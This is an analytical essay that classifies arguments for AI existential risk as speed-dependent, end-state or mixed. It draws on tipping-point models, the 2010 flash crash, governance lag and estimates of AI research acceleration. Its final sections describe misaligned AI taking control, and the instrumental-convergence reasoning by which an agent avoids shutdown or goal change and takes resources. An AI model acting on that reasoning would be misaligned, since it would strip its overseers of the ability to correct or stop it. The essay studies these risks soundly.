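# AI risk arguments sorted by what they rest on: the speed of change or the state in which it ends

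## Speed of change and end state: the distinction and how to test for it

Some reasons for thinking that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophe concern the speed of change. On this view, AI will transform research, weapons, work and government faster than people and institutions can adjust, and this mismatch will cause the damage. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, the research group Forethought expects the world to face some of its largest decisions with too little time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Other reasons concern the state in which the changes end. Perhaps machines or a few people will end up holding most of the power, and life under that arrangement will be bad however long the world took to reach it.

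Speakers often conflate dangers that come from the speed of change with dangers that come from the end state, which makes it hard to see what a remedy would do. Slowing AI down removes the first kind of danger but only postpones the second, unless someone uses the extra time to change the end state.

In a speed-dependent argument, people would avoid the bad outcome if the same changes came slowly enough. In an end-state argument, the bad outcome follows from where the changes settle, at any speed. A mixed argument needs a premise of each kind, or a premise that speed determines which of several end states comes about. Changes settle when they reach an equilibrium, which is a state that no participant has reason to leave on their own, or to which a system returns after a small disturbance. An equilibrium can be very bad. For example, two countries that would both rather disarm can stay armed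 for decades because neither gains by disarming alone.

### Two questions for any argument

Arguments about AI risk are often told as stories, which can make it unclear whether the harm depends on the speed of change or speed is only a background detail. Sorting an argument therefore starts with a written list of its premises, with each step from AI to harm on its own line. The argument can then be classified by asking two questions.

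The slowdown test is to ask whether the harm would still occur if the same changes took ten times as long, for example fifty years instead of five. The systems, their uses and the final distribution of power all stay as they are in the argument, and only the pace differs. Slowing AI in the real world would change more than the pace, but that is a separate problem. The factor of ten is arbitrary, though it is large enough to give people a working lifetime instead of a few years. A true end-state argument would hold at any factor, but another argument could in principle survive a factor of ten and fail at a hundred.

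The end-state test is the question whether the harm would persist or return once change had stopped and everyone had had time to adjust.

| Does the harm still occur at a tenth of the speed? | Does it persist or return after change stops? | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Speed-dependent |
| Yes | Yes | End-state |
| No | Yes | Mixed |
| Yes | No | A one-off cost of changing at all |

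The cases in the bottom row are real but minor. A family that moves house, for example, pays the removal firm once, whether it packs in a week or a year.

The end-state test can misclassify arguments about extinction, because extinction is always permanent. An argument that people will die out because change came too fast for them to respond would seem to have a premise about the end state, though it has none. For such arguments, a better test is whether people who survived the change would still face the danger. If they would not, the argument depends on speed.

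### A target that moves

The distinction has a counterpart in the mathematics of tipping points, the sudden large shifts that climate scientists and ecologists study. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts these shifts by mechanism. In bifurcation-induced tipping, conditions pass a critical level at which the system's resting state disappears or stops being stable. In rate-induced tipping, the resting state persists but moves too fast for the system to keep up. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks knock the system out of its resting state while conditions stay the same.

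Their model of rate-induced tipping is simple enough to work by hand. Take a system that is always heading for a target, the place where it would come to rest if conditions froze. It closes the gap at a rate m, so that its speed at any moment is m times the gap. Meanwhile the target moves away at a steady speed r. The gap therefore changes according to

d(gap)/dt = r − m × gap

and stops growing when the two terms balance, at a gap of r/m. That is the steady lag. The system also has a tolerance R, which Ashwin and colleagues call the tipping radius. If the gap reaches R, the system fails.

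Let m be 0.5 per year and R be 3. If the target moves at r = 1, the gap grows toward 2, where the system moves at 0.5 × 2 = 1, as fast as the target. The system stays behind indefinitely, under strain but intact. If the target moves at r = 2, the gap grows toward 4, and a system that starts with no gap fails when the gap reaches 3, after about 2.8 years. The dividing line is r = mR, which is 1.5 here.

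For a society, the target stands for what current conditions require of courts, schools, regulators or safety engineers, and the system's position for what those people and institutions have so far adjusted to. The gap between them is the adaptation lag. At r = 2 there are three ways to survive:

- lower r below 1.5, by slowing the change;
- raise m above about 0.67, by adjusting faster, as when a regulator rewrites its rules every year and not every five;
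- raise R above 4, by tolerating a larger gap, as a power grid with spare capacity tolerates a larger fault.

Only one of these involves slowing anything down. An argument that rests on speed is a claim about r, m and R together, so anyone who makes it needs to explain why m and R will stay where they are. Nobody has measured m or R for a legislature or a safety institute, so the model shows how to structure such an argument but provides none of the figures.

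If the target stops moving before failure, the gap shrinks by itself, halving about every 1.4 years at m = 0.5, so the harm passes, as a speed-dependent harm should. A short burst above the critical speed need not cause failure, because the gap takes time to build. If the target travels less than 3 units in total, even an instantaneous jump cannot cause failure. So a speed-dependent argument needs a premise about the size of the change as well as its speed.

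It is also easy to misread r, which is the speed of the target. It equals the speed at which conditions change multiplied by how strongly the target depends on them. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, point out that a system can therefore tip even when conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, provided the target is sensitive enough to them. The speed of progress in AI models is thus a poor measure of r, because a modest gain in ability might require institutions to change a great deal or hardly at all.

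A small difference in speed can determine the outcome, as Ashwin and colleagues found in a simple climate model that balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat. They moved the model's settings between the same two endpoints at slightly different speeds. At a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature drifted away and then returned, but at 0.19 it ran away. Slowing the change by about five per cent was therefore enough to prevent the runaway. That is encouraging if the current rate is just above the threshold, but it doesn't help anyone who can't tell where the threshold is.

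### A resting state that disappears

Now take a system that obeys

dx/dt = x² + λ

where λ (lambda) stands for outside conditions. While λ is negative there are two places where x can rest, at plus and minus the square root of −λ. With λ = −4 these are −2 and +2. The lower one is stable: nudge the system slightly away from −2 and it returns. The upper one is unstable and marks the edge of safety, since anything above +2 runs off towards infinity. As λ rises the two approach each other. At λ = −1 they sit at −1 and +1, at λ = 0 they merge, and for any positive λ there is nowhere to rest at all. The right-hand side is then positive for every x, and the system runs away from wherever it is.

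Speed hardly matters here. If λ climbs from −4 by 1 a year, it reaches zero in four years. At half that speed it takes eight years, and at a tenth, forty. The runaway comes somewhat after the crossing, a delay mathematicians call slow passage. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016) write in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* that the sudden change comes "no matter how slowly we change the parameter". Adjusting faster does not help either, because once λ passes zero the system has no target to adjust to.

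Stopping λ before it reaches zero does help, and so does changing the equation so that it has a resting state past zero. Remedies for an end-state argument have to take one of these two forms. Someone who makes such an argument about AI is claiming that machine ability, or reliance on machines, acts like λ, in that the present arrangement has no resting state past some level of it. A slowdown gives people longer to test that claim and act on it, but if they do neither, it only delays the end state.

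Reversing course is not always a dependable way to prevent a collapse. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) identifies conditions in a model beyond which turning back no longer prevents the collapse, and others in which turning back triggers it.

Ashwin and colleagues also studied a slightly different equation, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with μ a fixed positive number. As λ rises, both resting places move, but the distance between them stays the same. A system that starts at the stable one keeps up with it if λ rises more slowly than μ and loses it if λ rises faster. With μ = 1, the system keeps up indefinitely at a speed of 0.5 and runs away at a speed of 2. No slowdown could save the system in the earlier equation, but with λ inside the bracket, a large enough slowdown does. A runaway looks much the same in both equations, so arguments have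 to be sorted by their premises rather than by the catastrophe they predict.

Ashwin and colleagues also sketch the possibility that some systems tip when conditions pass slowly through a dangerous range but survive when they pass through it quickly. The mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee that slowing down is safer.

### When speed decides where things end up

The mixed case requires a system with more than one stable state. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek studied a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. Rabbits graze more as plants grow faster, as long as the plants stay small. They avoid overgrown bushes, where predators may hide, and cannot use plants that are too tall. The model has one stable state in which rabbits and plants live together, and another with plants and no rabbits.

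O'Keeffe and Wieczorek then raised the plants' growth rate from 0.75 to 1.35 along the same path at two speeds. At the slower speed (0.1), the herbivores multiplied in step with the plants and kept them cropped. At twice that speed (0.2), the plants outgrew the grazing. Past a certain density, more plants led to less grazing, which led to more plants, and the herbivores died out. The state in which plants and herbivores coexist remained stable the whole time.

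The two tests give different answers for this collapse. It does not happen at a tenth of the speed, so speed is essential. But once it has happened, stopping the change does not bring the herbivores back, because the state without them is also stable. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes rate-induced tipping as a landscape that shifts quickly while the system stays roughly where it was. If the system is pictured as a ball on that landscape, then in the mixed case the ground moves before the ball has time to roll, and the ball ends up on the wrong side of a ridge.

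We can use this picture to check for a mixed case without knowing any speeds, by supposing that the whole change happens overnight and asking which valley the system would then be in. In the grazing model, the herbivores can recover from an overnight jump from 0.75 to anything below about 1.08. They cannot recover from a jump well past that, such as one to 1.25, so there must be a critical speed somewhere between "overnight" and "very slowly".

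Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish this sort of irreversible tipping from a reversible kind, in which the system makes a large excursion and then returns to its original state. Certain nerve cells, for example, fire if the voltage rises fast enough but not if it builds gradually, even to a very high level. In the terms used here, an argument that AI will cause a reversible upheaval is speed-dependent, and an argument that the upheaval will leave society in a worse state that then sustains itself is mixed. The lag model alone cannot show which kind of upheaval would follow, because Ashwin and colleagues treat it as meaningless once the gap reaches R. Anyone who predicts that institutions will fall too far behind therefore still has to explain what happens to them next.

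### Three things that are easily mistaken for speed

How soon AI arrives is separate from how fast things change when it does. If the whole curve of AI progress moved ten years later without changing shape, r would be the same. The lag would be the same too, unless people had spent the ten years raising m or R. Proposals tend to combine the two. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 by slowing research. The plan includes both a date and a pace, and a critic could accept either without the other.

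*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates the date of human-level AI from the pace of what follows. For many of the assumptions he tries, Nick Bostrom finds it best to move quickly towards human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan combines an early date with a slow last step. The pace of that step, from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is usually called takeoff speed. Takeoff speed affects r, while the date affects it only, if at all, through what people do while they wait.

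The abruptness of the final harm is also distinct from the speed of change. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks, where an existential risk is one of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Decisive risks are abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risks build up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this gradual process to a frog in slowly heating water, and argues that most writing about existential risk neglects accumulative risks.

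An abrupt harm can belong to an end-state argument, because a sudden collapse can follow an arbitrarily slow drift, as it does in the system x² + λ. It is therefore unreliable to sort decisive risks under speed and accumulative ones under end state.

Accumulative risks can depend on either the speed of change or the end state, and the lag model shows that the repair rate decides which. Suppose disruptions add damage at a rate r per year, and society repairs a fraction m of the outstanding damage each year. With r = 1 and m = 0.5, the damage levels off at 2, and a society that can bear 3 survives. At r = 2 it does not, so slowing the disruptions would save it. If society repairs nothing (m = 0), damage reaches 3 after three years at r = 1 and after thirty years at a tenth of that rate, so slowing the disruptions only delays the collapse. Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk in terms of resilience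 that weakens over time, but leaves open how quickly it recovers between disruptions. Without that rate, we can't tell whether slowing AI would help against accumulative risk.

Bostrom's own pair of terms causes the most trouble, because the words sound so close. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he seems to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it adds up with the time spent there. The chance that a large asteroid strikes by 2030 is greater than the chance that one strikes by 2029. A step risk comes from passing into a new condition, and in general its size does not depend on how long the passage takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example. (Toby Ord's term for the same thing, as *A simple model of AGI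 deployment risk* notes, is transition risk.)

Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the difference between state risk and step risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient has a small risk of dying each day, which accumulates over time. This is a state risk. An operation would end it but carries a much higher risk of death during surgery, which is a step risk. There is no general reason to think that operating at half the speed would halve the risk of the surgery.

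A step risk in the plain sense is close to the opposite of a speed-dependent risk, although both concern the transition. Slowing the transition does not reduce a step risk unless the particular hazard depends on pace, as some do. State risks are also not the same as the risks in end-state arguments. An asteroid strike, for example, is a state risk that people already face. A settled world full of powerful AI might carry a yearly chance of disaster, which would be a state risk and would also support an end-state argument. Or it might be a bad place to live with no element of chance, which would support an end-state argument without being a state risk.

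In the mathematics, state risk most closely resembles noise-induced tipping, in which random shocks eventually dislodge a system even if every condition stays fixed. In one early climate model that Ashwin and colleagues discuss, the typical wait for a jump between a warm and a frozen Earth was about 100,000 years. Such a jump becomes more likely the longer one waits, so delay adds risk whenever the present is itself dangerous. Bostrom has tended to consider that added risk small where humanity's survival is concerned. In *Superintelligence* he judged the risks of staying in the pre-AI world small compared with the step risk from AI, and *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, gives this as a big reason for his dislike of rapid progress in computer hardware.

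### Ten arguments to sort

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, is a convenient source of arguments to try the tests on. It was published in August 2024 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. It lists the premises of each argument, either numbered or line by line, with a few objections underneath.

| Argument | Route from AI to harm |
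|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and those systems gain control |
| Second species | Superior abilities made humans dominant over other animals, and will make AI dominant over humans |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI becomes the better decision-maker, people hand most decisions over, and humans stop steering the future |
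| Loss of control via speed | Events outrun the time people need to make real choices |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and widens access to them |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the workings of their systems, and powerful ones do unintended things on a large scale |
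| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition whose results none of the competitors wanted |
| Large impacts | None: very large effects generally raise the chance of large risks |
| Expert opinion | None: median members of several expert groups put substantial odds on extinction or similar disempowerment, for example 0.4% to 5% |

Eight of the ten arguments describe a series of causes leading to harm, so one can imagine the series unfolding more slowly and check whether the harm still occurs. The "powerful black boxes" argument goes directly from ignorance of the mechanism to undesired consequences. It works better as a premise in a longer argument, such as the one about systems with the wrong goals.

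The "Expert opinion" argument doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen, so it can't be tested by asking whether slower change would help. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of extinction may have in mind a speed-dependent story, an end-state one, or several at once. The forecast may still be good evidence that there is something to worry about, though AI Impacts objects that none of these groups has a demonstrated record of forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. But it is not evidence about which remedy would work.

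The "large impacts" argument can't be sorted either, for a related reason. It is a generalisation about big changes, and sorting it would require knowing whether the danger lies in their size or their suddenness. AI Impacts itself objects that electricity has had enormous effects, yet nobody counts power companies as an existential risk.

Once an argument's premises are written out, their wording can show whether it depends on speed. "Loss of control via speed" has its speed premise in its name. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes Joe Carlsmith, who worries about too little calendar time between the first serious warning signs and highly capable systems. "Loss of control via inferiority" ends in a similar state, with humans no longer in charge, but none of its four premises mentions pace. "Catastrophic tools" has one premise about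 how fast dangerous technologies appear and another about how many people can get hold of them, and a slowdown may not affect both in the same way.

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the longer version on the group's wiki, contains an example of the confusion over dates. It illustrates "human non-alignment" with a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree on present policy but would each build a world that the others considered a radical loss. It adds that AI may bring this problem on much sooner than otherwise, before people have the tools to deal with it. That remark is about when the problem arrives, but the three would disagree at any date.

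The list has no separate entries for mass unemployment or war between states, although both figure heavily in public argument. A commenter on the blog post objected that a taxonomy is only worth having if people can use it, and that this one did not show how the types differ in what would mitigate them. Sorting by speed and end state partly answers this objection, because an argument's type determines whether slowing down can work at all. The number of the ten arguments that fall into each type is not a measure of danger, though. AI Impacts warns that the arguments often use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe, as "second species" and "competent non-aligned agents" more or less do.

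## Events that move faster than people can respond

Of the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list, loss of control through speed depends most openly on pace. Grace and colleagues set it out in four premises:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
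3. Relevant events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

Control here includes ordinary safety work, such as noticing a problem while it is small or understanding a situation before acting. Grace and colleagues compare it to stopping a car, where perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking.

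The third premise is a much stronger claim than the second. People lose some control in any period of rapid change, but the argument works only if change is so fast that they have almost no say in it.

It also matters what is supposed to be fast. Grace and colleagues list four possibilities, and slower AI development would not affect them all in the same way.

| What is fast | Example | Would slower AI development help? |
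|---|---|---|
| AI systems act | Trading programs place orders within milliseconds | Not by itself, because the finished systems are just as quick |
| Developers improve AI | A new model arrives before anyone has finished testing the last one | Yes |
| AI produces other technologies | A new weapon appears before any defence against it | Yes, unless existing AI is already good enough to produce it |
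| Society changes | Employers reorganise work before training courses catch up | Yes |

The top row differs from the others. Machines that act in milliseconds will still do so after all development has stopped, so the harm they cause can pass the slowdown test. Grace and colleagues treat this version as a form of another argument, in which people lose control because AI is superior to them.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

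In the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, often called the flash crash, machines acted faster than people could follow. Share prices had been falling for most of the day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The firm used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

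Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, which would have pushed the selling program to sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official investigation, longer-term sellers had by then sold about 80,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers had bought only about 50,000.

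The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day.

*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes the final second in detail. Many traders had left stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. One such order pushed the price from 1062 to 1060.25. That set off more stop orders, which took it to 1059, where another order for 150 contracts took it to 1056. Further stop orders were waiting below.

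At this point the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, because the stop orders had moved the price by six points. During the halt, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened at 1056.75 and climbed to 1097 within three minutes. By 3 p.m. most shares were trading near their usual prices again.

Duffy chaired the company that ran this exchange, so he had an interest in praising its safeguard, but events elsewhere partly support him. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders went to exchanges without that restriction, and the shares fell to one cent at 2:47:54. The comparison is imperfect because a single company's shares always have fewer buyers than a contract on the whole index. The selling program also kept running until 2:51, FOW reports. The E-Mini recovered while its largest seller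 was still selling, which suggests that buyers had mainly lacked time.

The price collapse depended on speed. Spread over a whole day, the same orders would probably have found buyers, and prices recovered once the rush stopped. But the market remained vulnerable, and another collapse followed in August 2015 despite new rules. A brake on the trading itself helped, whereas a slower spread of automated trading might have given regulators more time to prepare but would have led to the same fast market.

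### How long institutions take

AI capabilities advance from month to month, while legislation takes years, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large panel of experts. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, 20 months after the launch of ChatGPT. Under a 2026 amendment, its main rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

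*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides such delays into three kinds. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body.

- Observational lag is the time until a deployment and its effects become reliably visible.
- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable rule or a formal review. A public statement does not stop the clock.
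- Distributive lag is the time between measurable effects on wages, hours or employment and the arrival of help for the people affected.

The division is useful because a remedy for one lag may not fix another. Suppose robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while the workers go on picking and packing. The jobs still exist, so employment statistics show no change. A faster legislature would not help, because legislators would not know that the work had changed. Liu concedes that robots running on general-purpose AI are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use, so for now this is more a forecast of governance failure than a record of it.

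A government that wants to close the gap could start legislating earlier or enforce its laws faster. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) compares the two options with a simple model. AI's spread and the law's coverage each follow an S-shaped curve, and the area between the curves represents the burden on society. AI reaches its halfway point one year after ChatGPT's launch. The law starts at 1.67 years and takes two years to go from 10% to 90% coverage, so it reaches its halfway point at 2.67 years. In the simulation, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, and halving the rollout to one year cuts it by 30.3%.

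Almost all of this result follows from the form of the equations. The area between two such curves is close to the time between their halfway points, which is 1.67 years here. Starting earlier brings the law's halfway point forward by a year, or 60% of that gap, and rolling out faster brings it forward by six months, or 30%. Both plans reach 90% coverage on the same date, and starting earlier does better only because partial coverage begins sooner.

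Kim calibrated the law's curve only on the AI Act's dates and presents the percentages as illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that a law written a year earlier would be just as good. That is doubtful, because an early law may regulate the wrong thing. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences and hard to change once they are clear, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

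### Evidence that AI research is accelerating

The best evidence on the pace of AI development comes from a study of one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research there. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

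The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the main grounds for the conclusion.

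METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour must speed up to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because progress depends on both. If better methods depend equally on experiments and labour, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

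Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy them more computing power for experiments, and that counting this separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This dispute has limited bearing on the speed argument because legislatures have to adjust to the same pace whatever causes it, although the cause affects whether the pace will keep rising.

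A pace of change that keeps rising is much worse for people trying to respond than one that doubles and then stays constant, because no fixed rate of adjustment is enough to keep up with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in human labour or computing power.

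They measure each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. More efficient algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways: directly, through what researchers already know, and indirectly, by making AI systems better at research. Acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

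With invented values of 0.4 for the direct effect and 0.8 and 0.5 for the indirect links, the sum is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the last value rises to 0.9, the sum is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12, so growth speeds up.

Real values are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, a one-point gain on a standard index of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, and rising. On that estimate, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, but it could start to soon. METR later found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that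 Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

None of this measures how fast society is changing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills AI research needs but more slowly at other valuable work. Political and regulatory limits could also hold back its use. So the evidence for fast AI development is considerably stronger than the evidence that courts or schools face a doubled rate of change.

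### When the response speeds up too

AI can also help people detect dangers and respond to them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their list of counterarguments. If change and response both become twice as fast, the lag stays the same. This counterargument holds wherever AI speeds up the response by as large a factor as it speeds up the change.

Keeping pace with faster events is hard, because a response has several steps and AI may speed up only some of them. Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to deal with a new danger: 12 to gather evidence and draft rules, and 12 for consultation, votes and appeals. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole process takes 13.2 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast.

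Slow human and physical steps delay changes as well as the responses to them. A company that wants robots in its warehouses has to raise the money, obtain safety certificates and refit the buildings, so regulators may well keep pace. They have a much harder time keeping up with a software update that reaches millions of machines overnight. Each case has to be judged separately, by whether these steps slow the change as much as they slow the response.

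A government could respond faster by letting AI systems make the decisions. This might prevent accidents, but people would have little part in what happens, which is the loss of control the argument is about. The 2010 halt avoided this problem because people had written the rule in advance and it did only one small thing.

### A future that nobody steers

The fourth premise, that a future without human steering will probably be bad, does not depend on speed. It would matter just as much if people took two centuries to hand over their decisions. The argument for it is that human welfare depends on particular conditions, which a process not aimed at it cannot be expected to preserve.

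History is weak evidence that a future nobody steers would turn out well. Grace and colleagues record the objection that deliberate steering may matter little to whether civilisations survive. Nobody planned the growth of languages or cities, and countries have become rich under rulers who did not understand why. But people carried out those developments, and they could refuse to take part or copy a neighbour who was doing better. If humans were barely involved, this kind of correction would disappear along with deliberate steering.

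The outcome also depends on what replaces human choice. AI systems with decent aims might produce a good future, but undirected competition or systems with bad aims might not. Rapid change also doesn't explain by itself why people would still lack control after it slowed down. To conclude that the whole future will be bad, the argument needs a claim about the end state, which makes it a mixed argument.

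A narrower version of the argument depends only on speed. In this version, people fail to prevent an accident during the rush because they don't have enough time. It does not need the fourth premise, but it does need an accident large enough to destroy humanity or ruin its prospects. Grace and colleagues note that the burden of proof for such a rare event should be high. The 2010 crash mostly reversed itself within half an hour, so it does little to meet that burden.

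### Ways to respond faster

People can reduce this narrower risk without slowing AI by reacting faster. Automatic halts are the quickest way to do this. In 2010 the Dow's fall did not trigger the US market-wide halts, because it stopped just short of 10% at an hour when the rules required 20%. The current rules stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. They halted the market on 9 March 2020 (JD Supra).

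A halt works best when people are only temporarily short of time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. If shares really have become less valuable, a pause only delays the fall. Halts must also cover every route by which the activity can continue, as the Accenture case showed, and they need a reliable danger signal. In markets, prices provide that signal, but nobody has an equally good one for an AI system starting to cause harm across many organisations.

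Where a halt is too crude, legislatures can grant emergency powers before an emergency, so that the slow work of legislating is already done. Liu proposes something similar for workplace robots, with agreed signals that would trigger regulatory intervention. A standing power to suspend a dangerous AI system would follow the same principle. Its scope would be hard to set, because a narrow power may not cover the danger that arrives and a broad one invites abuse. Kim would have governments issue preliminary guidelines early instead of waiting for a flawless law.

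Any such power depends on someone noticing the danger. Liu wants standard reports on where autonomous machines operate and which tasks they take over. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could share, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency in their laboratories and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces. If companies shared these figures regularly, outsiders would not have to wait for a special investigation like METR's.

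AI companies have also tied some of their own rules to measured capability. An Anthropic policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

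Such rules can work only as quickly as the measurements they depend on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. When estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, a rule that applies at twice the old pace cannot take effect automatically. People have to decide whether it applies, and that takes time.

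## Takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals

In the best-known argument for AI risk, AI systems with the wrong goals become far more capable than people and permanently take control. This combines two entries from AI Impacts' list, "competent non-aligned agents" and "second species". In most versions, the systems also improve so quickly that nobody reacts in time, and one of them gets too far ahead for anyone to stop.

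Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument does not assume rapid change. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists its six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems, those with the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this will grow until humanity has no power left; and (6) that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. The premises include a date, 2070, but no rate of change. In contrast, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that includes an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far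 exceeds human ability.

With both kinds of premise written out, the argument looks like this:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Developers build very capable systems that pursue long-term goals | End state |
| Some of those goals conflict with human welfare | End state |
| Systems with almost any goal benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown (instrumental convergence) | End state |
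| Systems much more capable than people can take control and keep it (the second-species argument) | End state |
| Clear warnings come too late for people to act on them | Speed |
| People get only one chance to align such a system | Mostly speed |
| One system gains a decisive lead over all others | Speed |

The usual version is therefore a mixed argument. If change happened at a tenth of the speed, the bottom three premises would be much less plausible. The top four would be just as plausible as before, unless someone used the extra time to make one of them false.

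### Why different goals lead to similar means

Steve Omohundro put forward the idea of instrumental convergence in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence* (2014). It goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent, here a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, has some final goal that it pursues for its own sake.
2. Certain means help with almost any final goal. An agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and it can do more with extra money, energy, computing power and skill.
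3. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reasons to pursue the same means.
4. People use many of the same resources and might switch the agent off. An agent that gives little weight to human welfare has a reason to take those resources and prevent interference.

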